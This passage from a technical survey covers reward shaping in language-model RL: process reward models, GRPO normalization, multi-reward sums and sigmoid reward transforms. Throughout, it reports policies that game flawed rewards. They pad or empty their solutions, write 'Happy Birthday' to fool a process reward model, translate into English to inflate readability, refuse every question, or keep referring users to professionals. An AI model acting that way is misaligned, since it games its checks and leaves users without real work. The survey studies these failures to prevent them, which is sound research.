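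The later scores cancel from the total but still affect training. PPO credits a step with the rewards from that step onward. Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta, for every step but the last, these rewards add up to r_k plus the reward for correctness. PPO leaves out the matching −r_k because it is in the reward for the previous step. Training algorithms ignore earlier rewards when they credit a step, which is harmless if the step cannot affect them, but under Delta it can. In effect, each step is trained on its own score, and the scores do not accumulate.

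This leaves a small incentive to delay finishing. The last step receives credit only for correctness, so adding another step with a positive score brings slightly more credit than finishing does. Applying Clip before Delta removes the incentive because no step score is then above zero. This may partly explain why the combination did best in the experiment, although Gao and colleagues did not test this.

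### Results on MATH

MATH is a benchmark of competition math problems. Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always chooses the most likely next token, and sampled accuracy is its accuracy when it picks each token at random according to the token's probability. All the trained models below received the correctness reward.

| Training reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
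|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correctness only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plus raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Plus standardized step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Plus standardized step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Plus Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Training on raw step scores made the model far worse. Standardizing the scores (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) only delayed the collapse, perhaps because each step with an above-average score still received a positive reward.

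Clip and Delta score about 20 points higher than training with the raw step scores, but barely differ from training on correctness alone. Compared with correctness alone, Clip is slightly worse, Delta is 0.10 points better, and the combination is 0.86 points better. That last difference is 43 of the 5,000 test problems, not far from what chance could produce. Setting every step score to zero would have reached 30.58. The remedies therefore worked mostly by removing the flawed model's influence, since Clip sets most step scores to zero and Delta removes all but one of them from the total.

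Some useful signal seems to survive the combined remedy. Gao and colleagues trained six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with and without it. Its effect on greedy MATH accuracy ranged from −0.42 to +0.86 points, but sampled accuracy rose in all six models, by about 1.2 points on average.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the summing itself. The possible range of a sum grows with the number of steps, so they score a solution by its worst step instead. To do this within ordinary training code, they multiply each step's score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

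r*_k = r_k · exp(−r_k/T) / ( exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−r_n/T) )

With the paper's setting of T = 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have a weighted sum of about 0.1, compared with 1.8 unweighted. Under an exact minimum, padding a solution with extra steps can lower its score but never raise it.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. With summed step scores, training collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems also had answer checks, and by step 80 the average was around 30%. The policy had learned to write introductory thinking steps without solving anything. With the minimum step score and no answer checks, the average reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on answer checks alone. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems raised the minimum-score result to 53.3%. Most of that 5-point advantage over answer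 checks alone is fragile, because about 4.5 points come from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The evidence for faster training is stronger, as runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on a subset of MATH.

These averages also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out what happened afterward. Without answer checks, the minimum-based policy began exploiting the process reward model at step 270 by producing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless phrase doesn't reflect the absence of a solution after it. Taking the minimum makes padding useless but encourages the policy to omit steps, since a solution with no steps has no bad step. Adding the answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented this.

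Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, produced the same failure with another process reward model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult contest, with the minimum step score as the only reward. Within 100 steps the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. A model this small solves few AIME problems, so training had little correct work to reinforce. But correct work could not have outscored the exploit anyway, because no solution can score above 1.0.

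An earlier test in the same study had made this reward model look robust. The experimenters searched for strings of tokens that would raise its score when inserted into flawed solutions, and found none. But the search only covered adding text, so it did not test deleting the solution, which training could also do.

Clip has the same weakness, because an empty solution loses no points and so earns the maximum of 0. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the 5 points for a correct answer protected against this.

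### Bounded rewards that still depend on the number of steps

Gao and colleagues presented their remedies as ways to keep the total reward bounded. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) shows that a policy can still exploit a bounded reward. One of its rewards weighted a process reward model's judgment of the answer at 0.6 and the fraction of steps that the model judged correct at 0.4. This reward cannot exceed 1, but a policy can raise it by splitting correct steps into smaller ones. If one of five steps is wrong, the fraction is 0.80, and splitting the four correct steps into nineteen raises it to 0.95. The policy's solutions grew longer in this way during training. One problem that it solved in 19 steps at training step 80 took 39 steps by training step 270, with simple additions spread over several steps.

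Another of their rewards divided each step's reward of +1 or −1 by the number of steps in the solution, and this had the opposite effect. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while the only step of a correct one-step solution earned 1, so the policy packed whole solutions into a single step. Cheng and colleagues also saw the policy collapse to one enormous step when they subtracted the average step reward of other solutions from every step's reward, since solutions with more steps lost this amount more times.

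Rahman and colleagues got their best result by using the step judgments only to cancel updates. If a solution passed overall, its bad steps received no reinforcement, and if it failed, its good steps received no penalty. Accuracy on three benchmarks averaged 44.0%, versus 41.1% using only the verdict on the answer. But without a penalty on steps, this method also inflated step counts, because the reward model found few errors in very long solutions.

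*Cliff* (2026) explicitly states the condition for avoiding this kind of padding. The method gives partial credit to the part of a failed solution before its first mistake. Each token there receives λA − b, where A is the credit for a correct solution, b is a baseline and λ is the share that a failed solution may keep. Lengthening that part cannot increase the total reward as long as λA − b is zero or less. Clip meets the same requirement by capping step rewards at zero. With b around 0.05, the condition allows only a tiny λ, and the main experiments set λ to 0. The paper raises the fair objection that extra text before the first mistake may be real progress, which deserves credit. Only the judge that reads the text can distinguish such progress from padding.

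### Rewarding progress

If an empty step scores well because it leaves the solution on track, one can reward the change in the chance of success instead of its level. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) does this by estimating how often a second model, the prover, would reach the right answer from the text so far, and rewarding each step by how much it raises that rate. An empty step such as "Understand pattern" would then earn about zero.

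Setlur and colleagues trained models of 2 and 9 billion parameters with these rewards added to the reward for correctness. Accuracy was about 7 points higher than with the outcome reward alone, a far larger gain than Clip and Delta produced. The two experiments differ in models and training setup, but the contrast suggests that what a step score measures matters more than how it is capped. When they instead rewarded the level of success under a strong prover, the policies only rephrased the question. Progress rewards from a strong prover also work poorly, because the prover succeeds from almost anywhere and its chance of success barely changes from step to step. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies.

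Progress rewards also telescope, but the score left after the others cancel is the last one, whereas with Delta it is the first. This is harmless if the estimates are exact, because a finished solution is either right or wrong, and the sum is again the reward for correctness minus a constant that is fixed for each question. With a learned scorer, the last score can again be inflated. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), for example, the step differences add up to a learned scorer's rating of the complete response.

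Other recent methods borrow the form of potential-based shaping but knowingly give up its guarantee of policy invariance. *TACO* (2026) rewards tool use by the change in whether a trial answer is correct, and acknowledges that normalizing rewards within a group leaves it without an end-to-end guarantee. *SHAPE* (2026) breaks the invariance on purpose, because the original objective does not penalize long-winded reasoning. It discounts the potential more heavily after a long segment. This reduces the reward by roughly (1 − γ)·Φ, so padding is penalized most when the solution already looks nearly finished. At a discount of 0.95, a segment loses 0.045 if it starts from a potential of 0.9, but only 0.01 if it starts from 0.2.

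### Removing the step scores

Some developers have dropped process reward models from training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek abandoned them while developing its R1 reasoning model, partly because a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many kinds of process reward on logic and algebra problems and found none effective. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that process reward models often help select among finished solutions, but their advantage as training rewards is less clear.

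A compromise is to use the process reward early in training and then phase it out. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested this on agents that edit video. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell, and the agents often continued gathering evidence without committing to a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the decline. Agents trained this way averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 for agents that had never received a process reward.

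## Centering and standardizing scores within a group of answers

The critic that PPO relies on takes memory and computing time to train. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train the mathematics model DeepSeekMath, drops the critic and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. It is now one of the most widely used algorithms for training language models. Anyone who uses it transforms the scores, because it centers and rescales them within each group before the update.

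For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G answers from the current policy, scores them as r₁ to r_G, and gives answer i the advantage

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the update then works as in PPO, including clipping. GRPO adds the KL penalty separately from the scores.

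Suppose a group of eight answers from the running example contains three copies of A, three of B, one of C and one of D, the overrated answer. The table shows the scores after each step, then repeats the calculation with a much larger error, a score of 600 for D.

| Answer | Score | Centered | Standardized | Centered, if D scores 600 | Standardized, if D scores 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (three copies) | 0 | −1.38 | −0.74 | −75.6 | −0.38 |
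| B (three copies) | 1 | −0.38 | −0.20 | −74.6 | −0.38 |
| C | 2 | 0.63 | 0.33 | −73.6 | −0.37 |
| D | 6 | 4.63 | 2.48 | 524.4 | 2.65 |

### Subtracting the mean

Training tries to follow the gradient of the expected score. For a sampled answer y, an unbiased estimate of that gradient is r(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x), where ∇log π(y|x) is the change in the network's weights that makes y more likely. Now subtract from the score a baseline b that does not depend on y. On average, the subtracted term contributes

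E[ b · ∇log π(y|x) ] = b · Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = b · Σ ∇π(y|x) = b · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are. The expected gradient is therefore the same for every baseline.

The group mean does not quite qualify, since it includes the answer's own score. But a little algebra gives

r_i − mean(all G scores) = (1 − 1/G) · ( r_i − mean(the other G − 1 scores) )

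The other answers are independent samples, so their mean score is a valid baseline. Centering on the mean of all G scores therefore multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G, which is 7/8 for a group of eight, without changing its direction. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a similar algorithm, avoids this factor by subtracting the mean of only the other scores, as *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) explains. The proof applies to fresh samples, and reusing a batch for several clipped updates introduces some separate bias.

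Centering reduces noise in training by removing the arbitrary offset that the scores share. If the reward model gave four answers 100, 101, 102 and 106, uncentered training would raise the probability of every sampled answer with a weight of about 100, and the differences between answers would emerge only after many samples.

Centering and standardizing the scores does not remove the exploit, because D still scores higher than the other answers. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Mei and colleagues for the simplest case, in which each answer has its own adjustable probability and there is no KL penalty. If training follows the exact gradient and the starting policy gives every answer some probability, the policy converges to the answer with the highest expected score, which is D in the example.

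### Dividing by the standard deviation

The division does change the direction of training, in three ways. One of them limits the damage from an extreme score. Li and colleagues write the advantage of an answer with score r in a form that makes the limit easy to see:

A = √(G−1) · d / √( d² + G·V )

Here d is (G−1)·r minus the sum of the other scores, and V measures how much the other scores differ from one another (it is zero if they are all equal). The fraction can approach 1 but never exceed it, so no advantage can exceed √(G−1). For a group of eight, the limit is about 2.65, or 2.47 if the code computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator. In the table, D's advantage is already 2.48 with a score of 6, and raising the score to 600 adds only 0.17.

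This protects against the size of D's error, but D still gets the largest push in the group. D's extreme score also distorts the advantages of the other answers. When D scores 600, the standard deviation is so large that A, B and C get almost the same advantage, and C, the best answer, is discouraged as much as A instead of being mildly encouraged.

The limit also loosens as groups grow, from 1 for a group of two to 1.7 for four and 2.2 for six. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) varied the group size over this range while training a model to translate English into Japanese. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and an exploitable readability score. As the group grew from two to six, readability rose from 0.77 to 0.87, and accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64, below the untrained model's 0.66. These results fit a looser limit, although larger groups also gave the algorithm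 more samples to learn from.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If seven answers score 2.00 and one scores 2.01, that one gets an advantage of 2.65, as much as D gets with a score of 600. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.01 means that people would prefer the answer only 50.25% of the time. So once a policy writes answers of nearly equal quality, small biases in the reward model can drive much of the training. Methods such as Pref-GRPO replace the scores with comparisons or ranks partly for this reason.

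Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose four answers to one prompt score 0 and four score 4, while four answers to another prompt score 2.0 and four score 2.2. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.1. Centering alone would give advantages of ±2 for the first prompt and ±0.1 for the second, but standardization gives ±1 for both, which raises the second prompt's weight relative to the first by a factor of 20. The division also cancels any shrinking that applies equally to a whole group, which weakens the effect of sigmoid rewards under GRPO.

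When the reward is simply right or wrong, the same reweighting favors questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Bereket and Leskovec recount that Zichen Liu and colleagues saw this as a bias tied to question difficulty and in 2025 proposed Dr. GRPO, which keeps the centering but drops the division. Dr. GRPO also drops a separate normalization by answer length, which Liu and colleagues found biases models toward longer outputs. It keeps the pushes from near-ties small and follows the true gradient up to the factor 1 − 1/G. But it also removes the ceiling on the push, so D's push in the table is 4.63 with a score of 6 and 524 with a score of 600.

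Rewards can be rescaled without magnifying near-ties. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) divides by σ_p, the standard deviation of all past rewards for users with similar tastes, instead of σ_G, the group's own standard deviation. The resulting advantage is GRPO's advantage times σ_G/σ_p, plus a shift that is the same for the whole group. A group of near-ties has a small σ_G, so its advantages stay close together. The paper proposes the method to serve minority tastes, not to defend against exploitation.

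### The policy that GRPO settles on

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out which policies GRPO's update would leave unchanged, ignoring the clip. At such a policy, GRPO's estimate of the KL penalty has the same gradient as KL(π₀ ‖ π). This divergence averages over the reference policy's answers, whereas the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), averages over the trained policy's answers.

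The swap matters for exploits because the reference policy almost never produces them. Li and colleagues prove that if a policy shows some new behavior in a share ε of its answers and otherwise copies the reference policy, KL(π₀ ‖ π) is at most −log(1 − ε). Turning half of all answers into an exploit therefore adds at most 0.69β to the penalty, whether the exploit was originally one answer in a hundred or one in a billion. The usual penalty, by contrast, grows with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity.

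Vojnovic and Yun show that in groups of two answers, only the order of the scores matters. The better-scoring answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the gap between their scores. The objective then resembles that of methods that train on pairwise comparisons.

In groups of three or more answers, the advantages depend on the order of the scores alone only if there are at most two distinct scores, as when every answer is either right or wrong. If K of the G answers have the higher score, each of them gets an advantage of √((G−K)/K). With three or more distinct scores, the gaps between them also matter. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the middle answer an advantage of 0, but scores of 0, 1 and 6 give it −0.51.

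In very large groups, an answer's advantage becomes its score minus the policy's mean score, all divided by the standard deviation σ of the policy's scores. Vojnovic and Yun point out that dividing by σ is equivalent to giving the penalty a weight of βσ. As the policy concentrates on a single answer, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens relative to the scores.

In the running example, their conditions give D the following shares. The raw-score column uses the usual objective with a KL penalty.

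| Setting | Raw scores | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, D scores 6 | 58% | 10% | 50% |
| β = 1, D scores 600 | 100% | 10% | 51% |
| β = 0.04, D scores 6 | 100% | 96% | 99.8% |

Standardization makes the size of D's error almost irrelevant. With groups of two and β = 1, the mean true reward is 0.93, slightly better than the 0.89 from raw scores at the best β. But Vojnovic and Yun report that TRL, a common training library, uses β = 0.04 by default, and at that weight D gets nearly all the probability because it still ranks first. For a question with two possible answers, they prove that the higher-scoring one gets a probability of at least 1 − β in groups of two and 1/(1 + β²) in very large groups, however rare it was under the reference policy.

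### Overconfident forecasts

Standardization can do harm even when the reward is exactly right. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, which is highest on average for an honest forecast.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and half the answers in a group say 70% while the other half say 90%. The 90% forecast scores 0.25 higher than the 70% forecast if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it doesn't, so on average it scores 0.15 lower. But all the answers in a group share the same outcome, so standardization turns either gap into the same difference between +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore removes the larger penalty for being confidently wrong. The 90% forecast now gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, for an average of +0.4,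 and training favors it.

In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed the forecasts to the most extreme values available. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036 with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. PPO and RLOO gave 0.038 and 0.040. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in all four cases, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

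*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) extends the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. In large groups, standardization trains the model toward probabilities proportional to q(k)/(σ_k + ε), where q(k) is the honest probability of outcome k, σ_k is the standard deviation that the scores would have if k happened, and ε is a small constant to prevent division by zero. This may sharpen the forecast, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes, depending on the σ_k. In experiments with a forecasting agent built on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, dividing by the standard deviation worsened the probabilities but hardly changed how often the top choice was right.

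### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under an exploitable reward

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* offers evidence on whether the ceiling on advantages slows exploitation in practice. It tests three algorithms with a reward that is easy to exploit. The models, versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, answered questions about images, some harmless and some risky. One exact refusal sentence earned 5 points. Other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else earned −1, with a further deduction for length. The reward did not depend on whether the question was risky, so the highest-scoring policy was to refuse every question with that exact sentence.

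Training used 500 questions, groups of eight answers and β = 0.04. The study's judge model then labeled the answers to 500 further questions as exploitation or not, and did not count appropriate refusals of risky questions.

With GRPO, the share of exploiting answers was between 48% and 53% at all three model sizes, compared with 67–68% for RLOO. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that changes the clipping and the averaging over tokens, the share was 67.2% for the smallest model, 48.5% at 4 billion parameters and 45.5% at 8 billion. So GRPO was clearly the safest choice for the smallest model, but DAPO was the safest at 8 billion parameters, by a small margin.

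The study attributes GRPO's resistance to its normalization, which reduces the effect of extreme rewards. The arithmetic supports this. If one answer in a group of eight contains the golden sentence and the other seven earn −1, that answer's advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. RLOO also reached a high reward fastest.

However, DAPO shared GRPO's other settings and still did as badly as RLOO with the smallest model, so normalization cannot be the whole explanation. RLOO also differed from GRPO by subtracting the KL penalty from the reward. All three algorithms ran for two passes over the data, so GRPO may have been at an earlier stage of the same process when training ended. Comparing them at equal KL divergence would help settle this. Even with GRPO, about half of the answers were exploits.

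### Adding several rewards together

Many developers train on a sum of rewards, for example one for accuracy and one for style. The relative scale of the rewards then determines which one dominates. Centering or dividing the total doesn't correct this, because neither changes the balance between the rewards. Ichihara and colleagues show that in large groups with uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between each reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training. The same holds for Dr. GRPO.

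MO-GRPO, a method from Ichihara and colleagues, standardizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. Two uncorrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original scales. Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation, using an accuracy score and a readability score that varied more. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B. The win rates come from a language model, not used in training, that compared each translation with the untrained model's.

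| Algorithm | Japanese: accuracy | Japanese: readability | Japanese: win rate | Chinese task: outputs not in Chinese | Chinese task: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% | 70.7% | 28.3% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% | 5.6% | 71.7% |

The model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English instead. One of its translations, a simple English paraphrase of the English original, scored 0.99 for readability. The model trained with MO-GRPO did not do this, probably because the accuracy score had regained its influence on training.

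A further experiment suggests that MO-GRPO's benefit comes from balancing the rewards' scales. When Ichihara and colleagues standardized each reward with a mean and standard deviation measured once in advance, exploitation also disappeared. Repairing the readability reward, by heavily penalizing any output that was not in Chinese, helped GRPO about as much as switching to MO-GRPO. The repair raised GRPO's win rate to 71.5%, compared with 71.7% for MO-GRPO without the repair and 74.0% with it.

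Balancing the rewards also has a drawback when they conflict. On a general instruction-following task, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favors long answers with a reward for staying near a reference length. Training with MO-GRPO left both scores nearly unchanged, which avoided exploitation but also meant the model learned little.

Li and colleagues found a problem that putting rewards on the same scale cannot fix. They gave mathematics answers one reward for being correct and another for being shorter than 200 tokens, each either 0 or 1. In a second setting, they gave the extra reward to any negative final answer, a deliberate flaw that helps on only about 5% of problems. The table shows the share of test problems that the trained models solved in at least one of four attempts.

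| Training | 1.7B model, short answers | 1.7B model, negative answers | 4B model, short answers | 4B model, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| GRPO, equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Dr. GRPO, equal sum | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
| MO-GRPO, equal sum | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
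| GRPO, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| GRPO, extra reward only if correct | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

With the equal sum, all three algorithms failed. In the brevity setting the models typically wrote a bare guess of about nine tokens, and in the other setting nearly every final answer was negative. The sum caused these failures because it gives a short wrong answer the same reward as a long correct one. The short wrong answer is much easier to produce, so it yields more reward on average. For a simplified model with three possible actions, Li and colleagues prove that the average updates of GRPO and Dr. GRPO converge to the easier behavior from every starting policy under any rule that treats the two rewards alike.

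Standardization can undo the benefit of giving the extra reward a smaller weight. On a hard problem, a group may contain no correct answer. If the weight is 0.1 and only one of eight wrong answers is short, that answer gets 0.1 and the others get 0. Its advantage is then 2.65, the same as with a weight of 1. With centering alone, it would be 0.09. Li and colleagues tried weights between 0.1 and 0.5 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the reward for negative answers. Every weight led to nearly 100% negative answers, though smaller weights took longer. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse in this setting, perhaps because a stronger model produces fewer groups without a correct answer.

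In the simplified model, Dr. GRPO would preserve the rewards' relative weights. If no answer can satisfy both rewards, it produces the correct behavior whenever the ratio of the extra reward's weight to the correctness weight is less than the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. With GRPO, no weight is safe on every problem, because the range of safe weights shrinks to nothing as that chance falls. The experiments with language models used Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so this advantage is still theoretical.

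Giving the extra reward only to correct answers worked in all four settings. Every wrong answer then gets 0, however short it is, so there is no difference between wrong answers for standardization to magnify. With brevity as the extra reward, the share of problems solved was 3 to 5 percentage points lower than with training on correctness alone, and the answers became 33% to 44% shorter. This remedy depends on a correctness check that the policy cannot fool, since an answer that exploits the check would get both rewards.

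## Log-sigmoid and sigmoid rewards in chat training

Standardizing scores within a group limits how much one extreme score can change the policy. Limiting the score itself is more direct. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of ways AI systems can go wrong, lists a cap on the maximum reward as a possible defense against reward hacking. According to the survey, a cap can stop strategies that rarely succeed but yield enormous reward when they do. It cannot stop a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess from learning to close its eyes, because that robot collects only the ordinary full reward. The survey adds that developers may need to cap the total reward rather than the reward for each step. With only a per-step cap, a policy can still gain reward by adding steps, as padded mathematics solutions do.

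### A fixed cap creates a tie

In the four-answer example, a cap at 2 changes the scores from 0, 1, 2 and 6 to 0, 1, 2 and 2. D, the overrated answer, now ties with C, the best one. When scores tie, the KL penalty favors the answer that the reference policy produces more often, which here is C by a factor of 20. At β = 1, D's share falls from 58% to 2.5% and the mean true reward rises from about zero to 1.31. Rescaling the scores instead could not raise the mean true reward above about 0.89.

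The tie also survives stronger optimization. As β approaches zero, D's share under the cap approaches 4.8%, while with raw scores it approaches 100%.

These results depend on putting the cap in the right place. At β = 0.25, a cap at 2 gives a mean true reward of 1.83, while a cap at 1 gives 1.28 because C then ties with B as well. A cap at 3 leaves D one point ahead of C, which gives D 72% of the probability. The results also depend on D being rare. If the reference policy wrote D as often as C, the two would end up equally likely, and an exploit that is easier than honest work, like closing one's eyes, would end up even more likely. On a prompt where the answer scored 6 is actually worth 6, the cap at 2 lowers the mean true reward at β = 1 from 4.05 to 1.48.

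No single cap can suit all prompts anyway, because each prompt's scores contain their own arbitrary constant C(x).

### Rewarding the chance of beating a reference answer

Wang and colleagues, in their 2024 work on transforming rewards, derived a softer limit from a statement of what training should achieve. Suppose each answer is either good or not. The aim is then to sample from the reference policy's answers, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each answer's reference probability by its chance of being good. An exponent makes the strength adjustable:

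π_target(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(good | x,y)^(1/β)

KL-penalized training on a reward u has an optimal policy proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x,y)/β), where π₀ is the reference policy and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If u(x,y) = log P(good | x,y) and β = 1, this policy is π₀ conditioned on the response being good.

It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of that, so the reward becomes

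u(x,y) = log σ( r(x,y) − r_ref(x) )

where r_ref(x) is the reference answer's score. Both scores contain the same C(x), so the subtraction removes it before the curve can distort it.

At β = 1, the result is a filter that keeps each of the reference policy's answers with the probability that it beats the reference answer. If B is the reference answer in the example, the filter keeps A 27% of the time, B 50%, C 73% and D 99%. It keeps 46% of answers on average, so no answer can become more than 2.2 times as likely as before. D rises from 1% to 2.2% and would rise no further if the reward model had scored it 600. The mean true reward is 1.04.

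Wang and colleagues compare two very good answers, one that beats the reference answer 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. The raw scores are 2.3 points apart, so at β = 1 training on them multiplies the odds of the better answer by 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A reader would hardly notice the difference between two such answers, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

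Far below the reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line with slope 1, so improving a bad answer raises the reward about as much as it would with raw scores. Above the reference, the log-sigmoid flattens toward zero, so further improvement adds little reward. The reward flattens while the answers still need work if the reference is too low, but if it is too high, all the answers lie on the straight part and the transformation has almost no effect.

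### Fewer lists and fewer referrals to professionals

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human preferences collected by Anthropic, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train the reward model and half to train the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations on "I can't answer that." No stock reply would work for helpfulness, so they scored 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile as the reference.

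Wang and colleagues trained policies with PPO at many KL weights, each for 20,000 steps, which was enough for the runs to converge. The transformed rewards needed smaller KL weights to reach the same KL divergence, because a flattened reward pushes the policy less. They compared the policies at equal KL divergence so that a change in reward scale alone would not look like an improvement. At every KL divergence, the policies trained on transformed scores won more often than those trained on raw scores, as judged by both the larger reward model and the general-purpose language model.

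Policies trained on the transformed scores also relied much less on two known shortcuts. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores increasingly formatted their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores kept telling users to consult a doctor, a lawyer or a therapist. At similar KL divergence, policies trained on the transformed scores also produced fewer answers with very high or very low scores.

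An ablation tested centering and the log-sigmoid separately. Centering alone did not change the results, as expected, since subtracting a constant from all of a prompt's rewards does not change the KL-penalized optimum. The log-sigmoid alone gave worse results than raw scores because, without centering, the curve bends at a reward of zero, which is an arbitrary point for each prompt.

The logarithm also makes it easier to combine rewards. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total. The sum of the log-sigmoids is the logarithm of the product of the two probabilities. If the judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, this product is the probability that the answer beats the reference on both.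 It is 0.81 for the balanced answer and about 0.45 for the other, so the balanced answer gets the higher combined reward. When Wang and colleagues trained for both goals at once, they found that the transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores, with the largest advantage at high KL divergence, where the raw-score policies were exploiting the reward models.

### Training on the probability itself

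Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), samples M answers from the starting model and gives the policy's answer the reward

u(x,y) = (1/M) · [ σ( r − r_ref¹ ) + … + σ( r − r_refᴹ ) ]

The sigmoid reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that the answer beats a typical answer from the starting model, so it lies between 0 and 1. The table gives the slope of each curve, which is the extra reward per additional point of score.

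| Score minus reference score | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The two curves differ mainly below the reference, where only the sigmoid flattens. They are nearly parallel far above it.

Fu and colleagues argue for a reward that is bounded, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Among the curves they compared, those applied to centered scores gave higher win rates than the same kind of curve applied to uncentered scores, which agrees with the earlier ablation. A curve that rose slowly at first and leveled off abruptly slowed early learning and led to exploitation later. PAR used ten reference answers per prompt by default, but one worked about as well.

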